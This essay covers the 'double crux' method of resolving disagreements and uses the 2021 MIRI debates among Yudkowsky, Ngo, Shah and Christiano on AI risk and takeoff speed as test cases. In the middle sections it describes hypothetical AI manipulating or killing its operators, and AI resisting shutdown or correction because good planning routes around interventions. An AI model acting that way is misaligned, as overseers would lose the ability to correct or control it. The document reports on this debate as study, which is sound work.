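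One of Lewis's critics suggested combining many small reasons into a single higher-level claim and treating that as the crux. The reader who described one-sided cruxes had noticed that such hidden cruxes are too easy to create. You can always combine most of your reasons into one claim, or name the conclusion itself, and truthfully say that you would change your mind if that claim were false, but this doesn't help you decide where to look next.

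Sabien offered a different defence, that looking for cruxes teaches good habits whether or not people find any. He compared it to an experiment on breathing. People start to breathe strangely if you tell them you are studying their breathing, so you give them sums to do and measure their breathing while they work. In his experience, telling people to be open-minded and cooperative doesn't work well, but asking them to look for cruxes gets them to behave that way.

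He thought people should be able to learn any replacement for double crux in an hour and practise it in another, and that it should significantly improve the discussions of more than a third of those who tried it. He thought it unfair to compare people who had taken an afternoon class with philosophers who had trained for years. Lewis accepted that practising scales can make someone a better musician even though scales aren't good music. But he doubted that searching for something rare was good practice, and wanted evidence that it improved people's discussions.

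### How often people find one, and whether it helps

Sabien said his view of the double crux method would depend on how often people could find a double crux. He would value the method highly if they could find one in 40–70% of disagreements, and somewhat less at 25–40%. At 10–25% he would lean towards giving up work on it, and below 10% he would be confused, presumably because that would contradict so much of what he had seen.

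Dan, from CFAR, posted figures in a comment below Lewis's critique. Workshop participants had paired off, chosen a disagreement and tried to double crux for about 20 minutes, with staff nearby to help. Of the 124 people who filled in a short form afterwards, 49% answered "Yes" when asked whether they and their partner had found a double crux. The others chose "No", "Sort of" or "Almost".

That figure is within Sabien's highest range, but it is based on what people thought they had found. They had just learned the technique, and the form did not test whether settling the crux would change anyone's mind. They also chose their own topics, so the figure is weak evidence about disputes that people can't choose, such as the one over AI risk.

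In a separate exchange with readers, a CFAR instructor gave much lower estimates. The instructor thought that a conclusion depended mostly on one belief perhaps a third of the time. A reader extended this to two people. If each independently has a one-in-three chance of having a crux, both will have one in about a ninth of disagreements. Their cruxes also have to match, so the reader guessed that a double crux would be available about 5% of the time. The instructor agreed that this sounded about right for a genuine double crux.

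The difference between 49% and 5% probably comes partly from how "double crux" is defined. If it can mean an important point that two people disagree about, half of people may well find one in 20 minutes. Few will find a belief that would reverse both people's conclusions if each changed their mind about it.

CFAR's staff did not fully agree on how many cruxes a belief usually has. Sabien often found one that far outweighed everything else, whereas a colleague thought a typical belief had many. Lewis pointed out that this matters in practice, because someone who expects only one crux will stop looking once they find it.

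Another reader suggested that a student who admires the instructor and wants the technique to work could talk themselves into a crux that doesn't exist, and the instructor would count it as a success. The instructor thought this was plausible but had tried to allow for it. Part of this was checking whether beliefs changed as predicted when the evidence arrived, and sometimes they had not.

Dan's figures also give some idea of whether finding a double crux made a conversation better. Participants rated how valuable theirs had been from 0 to 10. The average was 8.08 for those who had found a double crux and 7.56 for those who had not. But there was a larger difference between those who had easily found an interesting disagreement, at 8.14, and those who had struggled to find one, at 7.08. He also gave the average for people who had managed both, and the averages for the other combinations follow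 from his totals:

| | People | Average value of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Easily found a topic, found a double crux | 43 | 8.35 |
| Easily found a topic, found no double crux | 43 | 7.9 |
| Struggled to find a topic, found a double crux | 18 | 7.4 |
| Struggled to find a topic, found no double crux | 20 | 6.8 |

People who had a good topic but found no double crux rated their conversations as more valuable than people who found a double crux but had struggled to find a topic. About half of each group, those with a good topic and those who had struggled for one, found a double crux. These figures suggest that a double crux may help a little, but two people who get on well might also be more likely both to find a double crux and to rate their conversation highly.

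A comparison of teaching methods would be more informative, and Sabien described an informal one. At one workshop, Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half the participants while Sabien and the other half discussed what makes conversations go well or badly. When both groups later tried to resolve disagreements, the double crux group did noticeably better. Sabien reported no numbers, and he pointed out that only the double crux group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific observations or predictions. Their advantage could have come from that habit alone. The groups also had different teachers, which may have affected the results.

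Sabien thought critics were ignoring a lot of experience. CFAR had taught several hundred people at workshops, and well over a thousand including short courses elsewhere, and he believed more of them had found the technique useful than had struggled with it. Tyre had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, though most of the cases he could remember were between CFAR staff, who knew the method unusually well. In *Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, the LessWrong writer Raemon observes that the technique had hardly spread beyond people close to CFAR, perhaps because it was too confusing to learn without conversation and plenty of examples.

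Lewis did not think more such reports should persuade anyone. The people judging the technique had developed it, and CFAR's income and reputation depended partly on good results. Participants had often spent a lot of money to attend, which gave them a reason to believe the workshop had worked. They might also have enjoyed the company and credited the technique. The reports could therefore be too favourable without anyone lying. Lewis compared them to testimonials for alternative medicine, where treatments that do no better than a placebo can have thousands of satisfied customers. He thought CFAR's own instructors, who taught people about these biases, should also have found this evidence unconvincing.

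Sabien offered to try a double crux with any sceptic and publish the result. Lewis declined because several hundred favourable reports had not convinced him, and he thought one more experience, even his own, should not make much difference. He also turned down Tyre's proposed bet on whether CFAR's future methods would resemble double crux, arguing that CFAR might keep teaching it whether or not it worked.

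Lewis preferred to bet on measurable results. He offered odds of 4 to 1 that if CFAR published a peer-reviewed study, it would find no significant benefit on an objective outcome chosen in advance. Participants saying that they had found the workshop valuable would not count as objective, but an independent judge's ratings of their conversations would. Another commenter was interested but thought that publishing in a journal would waste about 300 hours on bureaucracy, and suggested instead asking someone both sides trusted to decide whether the data were good enough for publication. Lewis agreed.

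## What did Yudkowsky, Ngo and Shah find they disagreed about?

As Lewis pointed out, people who enjoyed a conversation are poor judges of whether it worked. With a transcript, others can judge. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo began a series of written debates on a chat server that MIRI had set up to work through disagreements about AI. Rob Bensinger edited and posted the logs, according to *2021 MIRI Conversations*, the LessWrong index to the series. MIRI deliberately kept the edits to a minimum. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, joined in November, and MIRI published the log of his conversation in March 2022. They argued over the AI systems of the time, such as the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

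The conditions resembled those Tyre recommends, though nobody followed the double crux procedure. Ngo and Yudkowsky held three sessions of about four hours each, including breaks, moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares called the breaks, asked each man to paraphrase the other, and wrote up what he thought they had failed to get across. Everyone used the word "crux" freely. Yudkowsky opened by saying that he thought alignment was extremely hard, that some people seemed to disagree, and that they should resolve this, ideally that day.

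However, Yudkowsky tended to look for a step in the other person's plan that they didn't realise was hard, while Ngo mostly asked questions about how Yudkowsky thought AI worked. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had arrived with guesses about the main sticking point and things he wanted to say about it, so he sometimes seemed to be dodging Ngo's questions. They spent much of the time examining only one person's beliefs.

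### The act that would have to save the world

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and reason across as many subjects as people can. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few groups would have it for the first three months to two years after it became dangerous. After that, so many people would have it that someone would destroy the world. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AGI for a *pivotal act*, an action large enough to end the period of danger. His usual example is building tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which AI runs. He uses it to show how much power a pivotal act would need, not as a proposal. He argued that if people could perform a pivotal act without such powerful AI, they could do it now, and he knew of no such act.

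Ngo suggested a gentler alternative, having AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this was more dangerous than designing tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Sixteen minutes into the conversation, Ngo said that this seemed like a crux for him.

Whether AI could do the necessary research while it was still safe looked promising as a double crux. Yudkowsky's argument required that it could not, and Ngo would lose one of his main reasons for hope if that were true. Yudkowsky said later in the session that many people were optimistic because they thought some less dangerous use of AGI could save the world, and that this was a big crux for him too.

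They tried to work out which tasks would make an AI dangerous, beginning with mathematics. Ngo thought an AI could become far better than humans at proving theorems without having any goals in the real world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He thought people might manage to build an AI that found the proof by combining a vast number of memorised patterns, without ever learning to think in a general way. But he denied that alignment research was anything like this. Ngo saw alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem, and Yudkowsky thought science was riskier than mathematics because people have to understand and judge the answers, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to design experiments, which involves planning.

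Ngo then described an AI scientist trained only on experiments lasting a few hours or days, which might lose track of what it was doing if left to run for a month. Yudkowsky thought limits like this were sensible but not enough. He recalled a language model that developers had trained to attend to about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, but that then coped with about 4,000. He also kept asking what anyone would do with an AI weakened in this way, since he thought it was easy to build something safe if it was too weak to save the world.

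One reader of the log argued that AI should pass through a range of ability in which it is better than people at alignment research but still can't perform a pivotal act, since people can already do useful alignment research without being able to perform one. The reader accepted that AI might cross this range too quickly for it to help.

### Is the planning itself dangerous?

The next disagreement was about *consequentialism*, which here means choosing actions by their predicted results. Yudkowsky used the word to describe the work being done, though most people would use it to describe a mind. He argued that a plan to change the world has to anticipate obstacles and get around them, so whatever produces it must search through possible futures and select one that scores well. He thought a strong enough search was dangerous whatever carried it out. His example was a faulty time machine that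 has no feelings or desires but would be unsafe for anyone nearby, because it always does whatever will lead to the most paperclips.

To explain why this would make an AI hard to control, Soares compared a good plan to a laser that must hit a distant target. The plan has to include ways to refocus the beam if there is fog and redirect it if there are mirrors. People who shut down the AI are like the fog, and people who try to change its goal are like the mirrors. These people want the AI's plans to overcome every obstacle except their own interventions. Researchers call an AI's willingness to accept correction or shutdown *corrigibility*, and Yudkowsky believed it goes against the nature of good planning. At workshops, MIRI and its guests had tried to describe an AI that would let people switch it off but wouldn't try to make them do it, and by his account every attempt had failed.

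Ngo agreed that people would struggle to align an arbitrarily powerful AI. He was more interested in the first systems to surpass humans, and suggested two ways they might plan without being so dangerous.

One AI they discussed would work out the best plan for a hypothetical situation without trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. Yudkowsky thought this made sense and might be slightly safer. But he argued that anyone could give it the real situation as its next hypothetical, which might take only one line of code, and it would then produce the dangerous kind of plan.

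Ngo also suggested that training might produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators. He also doubted that training would separate the two kinds of thinking so neatly. He argued that although someone could in principle build an AI that can drive only red cars, the first AI anyone trains to drive red cars will probably drive blue ones as well.

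Yudkowsky repeatedly objected when Ngo summarised him as saying that safe designs were impossible. He said people could build even a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5 if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. His claim was about what people would build first, with little time and no textbook. To refute this, Ngo would have had to show that people were likely to find a safe design in time, not just describe one.

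In the second session, on 8 September, Ngo asked what made designing nanotechnology so different from predicting how proteins fold, which AlphaFold 2 already did without endangering anyone. Yudkowsky said this might be a crux for him, because if the two tasks needed the same kind of thinking, people could perhaps design nanomachines safely with a successor to AlphaFold. This was the best candidate for a double crux in the exchange, since it was about a specific technical task and Yudkowsky had said what he would conclude if he was wrong. A facilitator following Tyre's procedure would then have asked whether Ngo would become more pessimistic if the tasks did need different kinds of thinking. But Ngo had already suggested moving on, and they spent the rest of the session on other things.

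Soares proposed his own candidate in notes he wrote four days later. He expected AI that relied on memorised patterns to be too weak to save or destroy the world. He thought the serious alignment problems would begin after a sudden change, when AI started to make deep, coherent plans. He suspected that Ngo thought this change was unlikely, and asked Ngo to confirm or correct him.

### From AI to what makes a theory trustworthy

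When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, they started with Ngo's doubts about how Yudkowsky reasoned. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at improving itself. AI had since become much more capable without it. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had trusted one powerful idea too much, and was perhaps doing so again with consequentialism.

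Yudkowsky replied that he had been right about what would happen once an AI was capable enough, but that other things had happened first. Ngo pointed out that an argument for extinction also has to assume that nothing else will happen first, and that another surprise might make consequentialism matter less. Yudkowsky said he already allowed for this when he talked about the possibility of a "miracle". Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean an event with almost no chance of happening. Yudkowsky considered miracles worth preparing for, though he gave humanity less than a 10% chance of being saved by one, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of it. The two had been using the word for very different probabilities, as Kent's analysts had with "serious possibility", and Ngo said he was now much less sure how far they disagreed about how AI would think.

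They moved on to utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it, and an agent that follows expected utility theory weights these numbers by how likely each outcome is. Agents that break the theory's rules can give up things they want and get nothing in return. In Soares's example, a plan trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, which loses an orange. Yudkowsky thought Ngo would need to work through dozens of examples like this to understand why the theory applied to AI, but he did not know how to set them.

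Ngo asked, as a quick clarification, what the theory had successfully predicted, and they argued about it for most of an hour. Yudkowsky said it predicts that people will want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops someone making money, they will look for a way around it. Ngo replied that everyone expected these things anyway. He said people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, which is why science asks for predictions in advance. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from. He said people who refused to draw conclusions from them would still make predictions about AI, but from theories they had not stated.

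Yudkowsky and Ngo returned to the point in public comments, which Bensinger collected at the start of the last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Yudkowsky thought Ngo was judging a tool as if it were a discovery. Newton's theory of gravity has to predict where the planets will be, but nobody expects calculus to do so on its own. Ngo said he needed some way to tell a precise concept from an evocative metaphor, and that if Yudkowsky couldn't explain the whole concept to him, impressive predictions were the next best evidence.

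Soares thought Yudkowsky and Ngo might have found a "meta-crux", a disagreement about which conclusions people can draw from which observations. He suggested that it could explain why Yudkowsky was confident about a few outcomes while Ngo considered many possible. It is a difference in worldview, like Ana's and Ben's views of timetables, and no fact about AI would settle it directly. Neither Yudkowsky nor Ngo wanted to pursue it, and they changed the subject.

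They disagreed in a similar way about governments. Yudkowsky expected them to do nothing about AGI or to do exactly the wrong thing, and cited American regulators who had stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests. Ngo answered that the pandemic could also suggest that governments will make enormous sacrifices to restrict a technology that might do great harm. Few people had forecast such severe lockdowns, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't. Ngo was showing that Yudkowsky had picked the pessimistic interpretation of an event that allowed others, not predicting that governments would handle AI well.

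Near the end they returned to AI and asked how quickly it would become dangerous. Soares suggested that much of Ngo's hope rested on a long period when AI was very useful but not yet dangerous, which would give people time to practise alignment and perhaps to save the world. Yudkowsky did not expect such a period, though he first said he couldn't rule it out. He later added that he had understated his confidence and would be very pleasantly surprised if it lasted five years.

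Ngo asked Yudkowsky for predictions. The least ambiguous was that the first AI able to make two strawberries identical down to their cells would also be able to end the world. Ngo found this helpful, but nobody can test it without taking the risk in dispute, which is also the flaw in Ruth and Karim's extra three months. Yudkowsky also said he wouldn't be surprised to see online companions that held humanlike conversations before the world ended. These have since appeared, but Ngo had expected him to name something more advanced, so their appearance doesn't help decide between the two views.

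At the end of the discussion, Ngo said that he understood the broad outline of Yudkowsky's views but had not changed his mind much. He expected to move somewhat toward those views after thinking them over, though probably not most of the way, and wasn't sure what would resolve the remaining disagreement. He was surprised that the crux had seemed to depend so heavily on how fast AI would advance, which Yudkowsky discussed with Paul Christiano the same day.

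Ngo set out his own case eleven days later in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He began by observing that AI had met several grand challenges, including chess, while being far less general than people had thought necessary. According to MIRI's summary, he expected narrow AI to surpass humans at many kinds of scientific research, and had some hope for training in which people reward AI for doing limited tasks well. This is close to the belief he had called a crux sixteen minutes into the first session. It seems to have been important to his view all along, but most of the third session was about other things.

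### Did Shah do better?

In November, Shah sent Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their debate to check. He gave Yudkowsky's argument in four steps:

1. People will keep improving AI until they reach AGI, and will then either use it for a pivotal act or see the world destroyed.
2. Either result requires plans that only consequentialist reasoning can produce.
3. Developers select AI for doing impressive things, which doesn't determine what goals it has, and most goals give it a reason to seek power.
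4. None of the proposed remedies seems to work.

Yudkowsky objected to Shah's calling this his "main argument", because he had chosen his words to answer Ngo's questions and would have said something different to someone else. Shah then asked, in effect, whether the argument was a crux. He wanted to know whether losing it would change Yudkowsky's view a great deal, or hardly at all because Yudkowsky had several independent arguments. If Yudkowsky couldn't say, Shah would call it Yudkowsky's argument in that conversation. The published version, in the Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022), uses the cautious wording.

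Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had spent so long on self-improvement in 2008, and on consequentialism in 2021, because his listeners didn't accept those points. He would have explained different things to a different audience. His conversations were therefore likely to reveal what the other person doubted, which might not be what his own conclusion depended on.

Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that consequentialist reasoning was frightening, that high-impact plans required it, and that people would build AI capable of it. He was more optimistic because he thought imperfect safety measures might work until AI was good enough for a pivotal act, the AI's goals might turn out well enough without much effort, and people might agree to avoid the most dangerous projects. He wished the debate had focused on whether narrow AI could improve alignment research, which seemed to him a major crux.

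Shah and Yudkowsky discussed this on 6 November. Yudkowsky suspected that people were hopeful about such AI because they described it too vaguely, picturing it inventing nanotechnology when asked how useful it was and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it was. He asked for an example, and Shah suggested AI that labels the parts of a neural network in words people can understand, AI that rewrites the network as readable code, and AI that searches for inputs that would make another system behave badly.

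Yudkowsky had thought of similar tools and wanted to try some of them, but didn't expect them to be enough. He said people might learn from better tools that an AI was planning to kill everyone, and still have no way to stop it. The phrase "help with alignment" had been used for three different things. One was an AI that reviewed the literature, which would be safe but too weak to matter. Another was an AI brilliant enough to hand over a complete solution, which would be powerful enough to kill everyone. Shah meant the third, tools to help people understand and correct neural networks. Less than forty minutes after giving his examples, he concluded that whether AI could provide such tools was not the crux, although he had thought it the most important candidate.

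Next, Shah asked Yudkowsky for an example of how AI might cause a disaster. Yudkowsky imagined a much larger version of MuZero, an AI that plans its moves in games, which had also learned from text, puzzles and robots. It would realize that people were behind some of its problems and start to manipulate those people. Its developers would see the warning sign but could only hide it, while AGI became easier for everyone else to build. Shah doubted that this would happen as fast as Yudkowsky seemed to think, but said the speed did not seem to be a crux. He said that if he believed alignment was as hard as Yudkowsky did, he would also think humanity was in trouble, unless people had already agreed not to race.

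The next day, Shah named the difficulty of alignment as the main crux and the chance of global coordination as a less important one. The main crux was real for him, but it nearly restated the original dispute, as the crux about the harms of advertising had for Tyre's participants. Soares was not convinced, and wanted Shah first to explain, in terms Yudkowsky would accept, what other problems Yudkowsky saw and why better tools would not solve them.

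They had also found a more specific disagreement, about what would happen if people trained an AI by judging its behaviour in situations where it was too weak to do harm, and then used it in situations where a mistake could kill everyone. Shah saw no strong reason to expect this to go well or badly. Yudkowsky was confident that it would go badly, because he expected the AI's planning ability to carry over to the new situations and its corrigibility to fail. Shah wasn't clear why Yudkowsky was so sure. He used the coloured cars to make the opposite point, that good behaviour might carry over too, since nobody would assume a robot trained only on blue cars must drive red ones badly.

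Before they got far with this, they became confused about the word "corrigibility". Shah gave the example of an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences but is unsure what they are, so it asks questions and avoids irreversible actions. Yudkowsky replied that it would stop accepting correction once it thought it had learned enough. This would be harmless if it had learned the right preferences, but Yudkowsky wanted corrigibility as protection in case its designers had made a mistake. Shah had been thinking of it as a way for an AI to find out what people want. He realised that he had mixed up two ideas that he and his colleagues had once carefully kept apart. By the next morning he had decided that everyone meant much the same behaviour but valued it for different reasons.

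Shah also thought of a way to test Yudkowsky's claim without any AI. If corrigibility and good planning conflict, then a much more intelligent version of Yudkowsky should be unable to give an alien civilisation a plan that would improve its world and that the aliens could still correct. Shah found this conclusion odd, but couldn't see how Yudkowsky could avoid it.

Shah got closer to a crux than Ngo had, mainly because he kept asking for examples and saying whether each disagreement mattered to him. But it may have been a crux only for Shah. He would have lost much of his reason for optimism if he had become convinced that corrigibility would fail in dangerous situations. Yudkowsky might have stayed pessimistic even if he had learned that it would hold in those situations, because he saw other ways for alignment to fail. For example, he thought training could produce an AI with goals its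 designers had not chosen, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes but humans don't explicitly aim to do that. Yudkowsky warned Shah that his list of problems was not complete, and he had told Ngo that removing five reasons for failure doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. Any one of his reasons for believing that people will fail to align AI could be enough, whereas the general case for worry needs all four of its premises to hold.

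### Who changed their mind?

None of the three reported changing their overall view of the risk during these conversations, but Shah reported a smaller change after reading the log of 14 September. In it, Yudkowsky argued that AI would do little for economic growth before it became dangerous, because regulations already prevent people from using much existing technology, such as cheap factory-built houses. Shah called this a fair point and became somewhat more inclined to expect few advanced systems to be in use before dangerous ones arrived. He wasn't sure how much this changed his probability of catastrophe.

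Yudkowsky said that the rise of deep learning and events such as the success of AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, had changed his views a lot, but that he didn't remember Christiano's arguments about AI progress changing them at all.

A reader did change position in the LessWrong comments on the first log, over much the same question that Shah and Yudkowsky had reached. The reader asked why competence should carry over to new situations any better than alignment. The reader argued that if people reward an AI for competent answers while they can still understand them, it may go on to give competent answers that they can't understand, and that rewarding it for aligned answers ought to work the same way. Another commenter replied that almost any complicated long-term goal rewards competence, but very few reward exactly what people want, and a slightly wrong reward can still teach an AI the wrong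 thing. The first reader thought about people who gain power and then act against the values of their society, could find no natural counterexamples, and moved towards the other commenter's view.

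## Can a bet settle a disagreement about how AI will develop?

Ngo left his debate with Yudkowsky surprised at how much seemed to depend on how fast AI would advance. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, disagreed with Yudkowsky about this. In September 2021 they discussed it over several days in the MIRI series, with help from Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. Christiano wanted to bet. Two people can bet without agreeing on whose theory is better, as long as they give different odds on something both can later check.

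### Two pictures of takeoff

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from useful to overwhelming. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson told Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would arrive like the Industrial Revolution, over decades, with each invention making the next one possible. Christiano also expected a gradual takeoff, though a faster one. He thought the world economy would double within four years before it first doubled within one, so people would see AI transform the economy before it became overwhelming. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that he expected AI to do little for the economy until it crossed a threshold and no longer needed the human economy.

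Yudkowsky said that one day the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew, and that nobody could have predicted this by studying how earlier vehicles had affected travel. Cotra explained that Christiano drew a different lesson, because the first flight changed travel very little and aircraft became important only after decades of investment. In Christiano's view, AI had already reached the equivalent of the first flight and was now in the decades of investment.

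Christiano and Yudkowsky made their disagreement more exact by imagining how long an AI would take to make itself superintelligent without human help. They agreed that an AI that could do this in two hours would be built after one that needed two years. Christiano thought it would come years later, because the time needed would fall steadily. Yudkowsky thought the time might fall so suddenly that the gap between the two AIs would be less than two years.

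Yudkowsky thought takeoff speed mattered a great deal to the risk because, he said, much of the threat came from AI getting stronger too fast for anyone to correct it. Christiano thought the danger from misaligned AI was almost independent of takeoff speed, though a fast takeoff would make it more valuable to prepare early. He did not expect a fast takeoff, but still saw perhaps a 50% chance that he would be dismayed at the state of alignment when the time came. Takeoff speed was therefore a poor candidate for a double crux about risk. If Christiano had been persuaded that takeoff would be fast, he would have changed his mind about how much warning people would get, but perhaps not much about whether AI was dangerous.

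### Looking for something to bet on

Yudkowsky claimed that events kept surprising people who reasoned as Christiano did, which annoyed Christiano. Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Christiano thought it was less of a departure from earlier progress than Yudkowsky did. He argued that if his way of reasoning was so unreliable, Yudkowsky should be able to beat him at predicting something. He offered to bet on any number Yudkowsky chose, such as AI test scores, wages or the size of an industry.

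Yudkowsky struggled to choose a bet because he, like Christiano, would have made most near-term forecasts by extending the trend. He imagined predicting that AI would go from amateur to champion faster in each new field. Someone would then collect the data, Christiano would extend the same trend, and each man would claim that his own theory had predicted it. Both thought the present world looked just as their own theories implied.

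Cotra suggested betting on a basket of AI tests. Yudkowsky would win if progress on more than a certain number of them jumped above trend within two or three years. He agreed in principle but expected trouble over what counted as a jump. He also thought they would both end up setting their odds from past data again.

The events that would clearly separate Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views tended to come too late to settle a bet. Yudkowsky said that if anyone spent $10 trillion on training one AI model, or if ordinary good programmers earned $20 million a year, the world would look much more like Christiano's than his. But Christiano hadn't said that these things would happen by any particular date, so he couldn't lose a bet on them. Christiano later offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet early unless the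 world was about to end, so they would have had to invent a rule for paying him just before it did.

Even a large difference in odds could be misleading. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world economy was growing by 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. Yudkowsky wasn't ready to go that high, and explained that any high figure would mostly reflect his doubt that such growth would happen before the world ended. He gave the proof only a 40–65% chance of coming before the world ended, depending on how long that took. They could have bet on this and learned little about their disagreement.

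They found their best lead on 24 September. Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, one clever idea improved AI as much as four times the computing power would. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Christiano checked the original paper and estimated that the transformer had been worth about 100 times the computing power for translating English into German, and about 10 times for English into French. He had not expected such a large gain and counted it as evidence against his view. But he predicted that gains from single ideas would shrink as the field grew, whereas Yudkowsky expected more large gains.

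This was close to the reason Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff, and they could have checked it within a few years. They tested it on an imaginary case in which DeepMind releases a superb translation program in 2023. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's existing translator was by then and whether the new program had found a real market. Yudkowsky doubted that any company would publish the figures needed to compare computing power. They also had to decide which fields were already crowded enough for a big jump to be surprising. Christiano said they should follow it up another time, but it did not become the bet the exchange is known for.

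### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano found their bet in November, in online comments on the published conversations. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if an AI won a gold medal in 2024. Christiano put the chance at about 1% for 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025.

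A reader mentioned that the forecast on Metaculus was about 8%. Yudkowsky doubled this and said his own probability was at least 16%, though he would have to look into it before saying how much higher. Christiano looked through ten past Olympiads and found them easier for a machine than he remembered, partly because contestants sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems. He thought a very impressive program might have won gold in two of those years, would have found gold tough but possible in four, and would probably have failed in the other four. He raised his probability of gold to 8% and put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined as usually the sixth, at 4%.

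Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms in early 2022 and treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. They staked no money. The winner would receive "epistemic credit", meaning that people should trust his forecasts more. How much more depends on how much likelier the winner had thought the result was:

| Result by the end of 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Whom it favours |
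|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | Yudkowsky, by 2 to 1 |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | Christiano, by about 1.1 to 1 |

Forecasters often measure evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. A gold would be one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, and no gold would be log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, for Christiano. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would raise their trust in Yudkowsky from 50% to 67% after a gold, but would raise their trust in Christiano from 50% to only 52% if there was no gold.

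Neither man could expect to learn much from this question. If the right probability was 16%, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of evidence 16% of the time and lose 0.13 bits the rest of the time, for an average gain of 0.05 bits. If it was 8%, Christiano would gain 0.04 bits on average. Either man would have needed roughly a hundred independent questions like this one to expect odds of 20 to 1 in his favour.

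If Yudkowsky had given an event a 75% chance and Christiano had given it 25%, the outcome would have provided about 0.8 bits of evidence on average, at least 16 times as much. One reader urged them to find something Yudkowsky thought was more likely than not. Yudkowsky replied that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years to which he gave 75% and Christiano 25%.

Christiano said how he would change his mind before he knew the result, which may be the most useful part of the post. If an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a hard (very fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. These are large changes, so the result was an important consideration for him, but it was not a crux, because even after losing he would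 not have thought a hard takeoff more likely than not.

His figures also imply that if no AI won gold, he should lower his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%, since an 8% chance of 50% and a 92% chance of 28% average to about 30%. They also imply that he expected no gold whether or not takeoff was going to be hard, giving it about a 13% chance if it was and 6% if it wasn't.

### What happened in July 2025

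On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same result for a version of its Gemini model. Each model solved five of the six problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Former medallists graded OpenAI's answers, and the Olympiad's own coordinators graded DeepMind's.

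Readers of Christiano's post disagreed at first about whether OpenAI's result met the terms. One thought it didn't yet but was close to a win for Yudkowsky, and another thought it was enough that the technical ability existed. The rules of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, accepted a company's own grading if it looked defensible. A reader later wrote that Christiano had confirmed the gold. That report is second-hand, but the event did happen, and Yudkowsky had thought it twice as likely as Christiano had.

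Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule. He had thought a program was more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem, because several problems might happen to suit machines in a given year. He had also written that a gold without the hardest problems would change his mind in the same direction as solving them would, but somewhat less.

### Did the result say anything about takeoff?

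The forecasts were only loosely connected to the two men's theories. Yudkowsky got 16% by doubling someone else's number. Christiano described his forecast as a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. When a reader objected that one result should hardly affect how much people trusted either man, Christiano largely agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

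He had also explained why the Olympiad would not test several parts of the takeoff dispute. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so they weren't disagreeing about how intelligence works. Theorem proving had almost no past trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in it, so a sudden success would not refute his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. And since it earned little money, the result wouldn't show whether companies would invest heavily in useful AI before it became dangerous.

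People could also expect an AI to win IMO gold without expecting a fast takeoff. One reader who took Yudkowsky's side said they had different reasons, and believed most deep-learning researchers would give a probability above 16%. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a LessWrong post, describes a separate bet from 2023, made at even odds against Michael Vassar. The writer thought a language model could suggest steps in a proof and improve through practice, much as AlphaZero had learned board games. If someone gave gold a 50% chance beforehand, the result favored their forecast over Yudkowsky's 16% by about 3 to 1, more than it favored Yudkowsky's over Christiano's.

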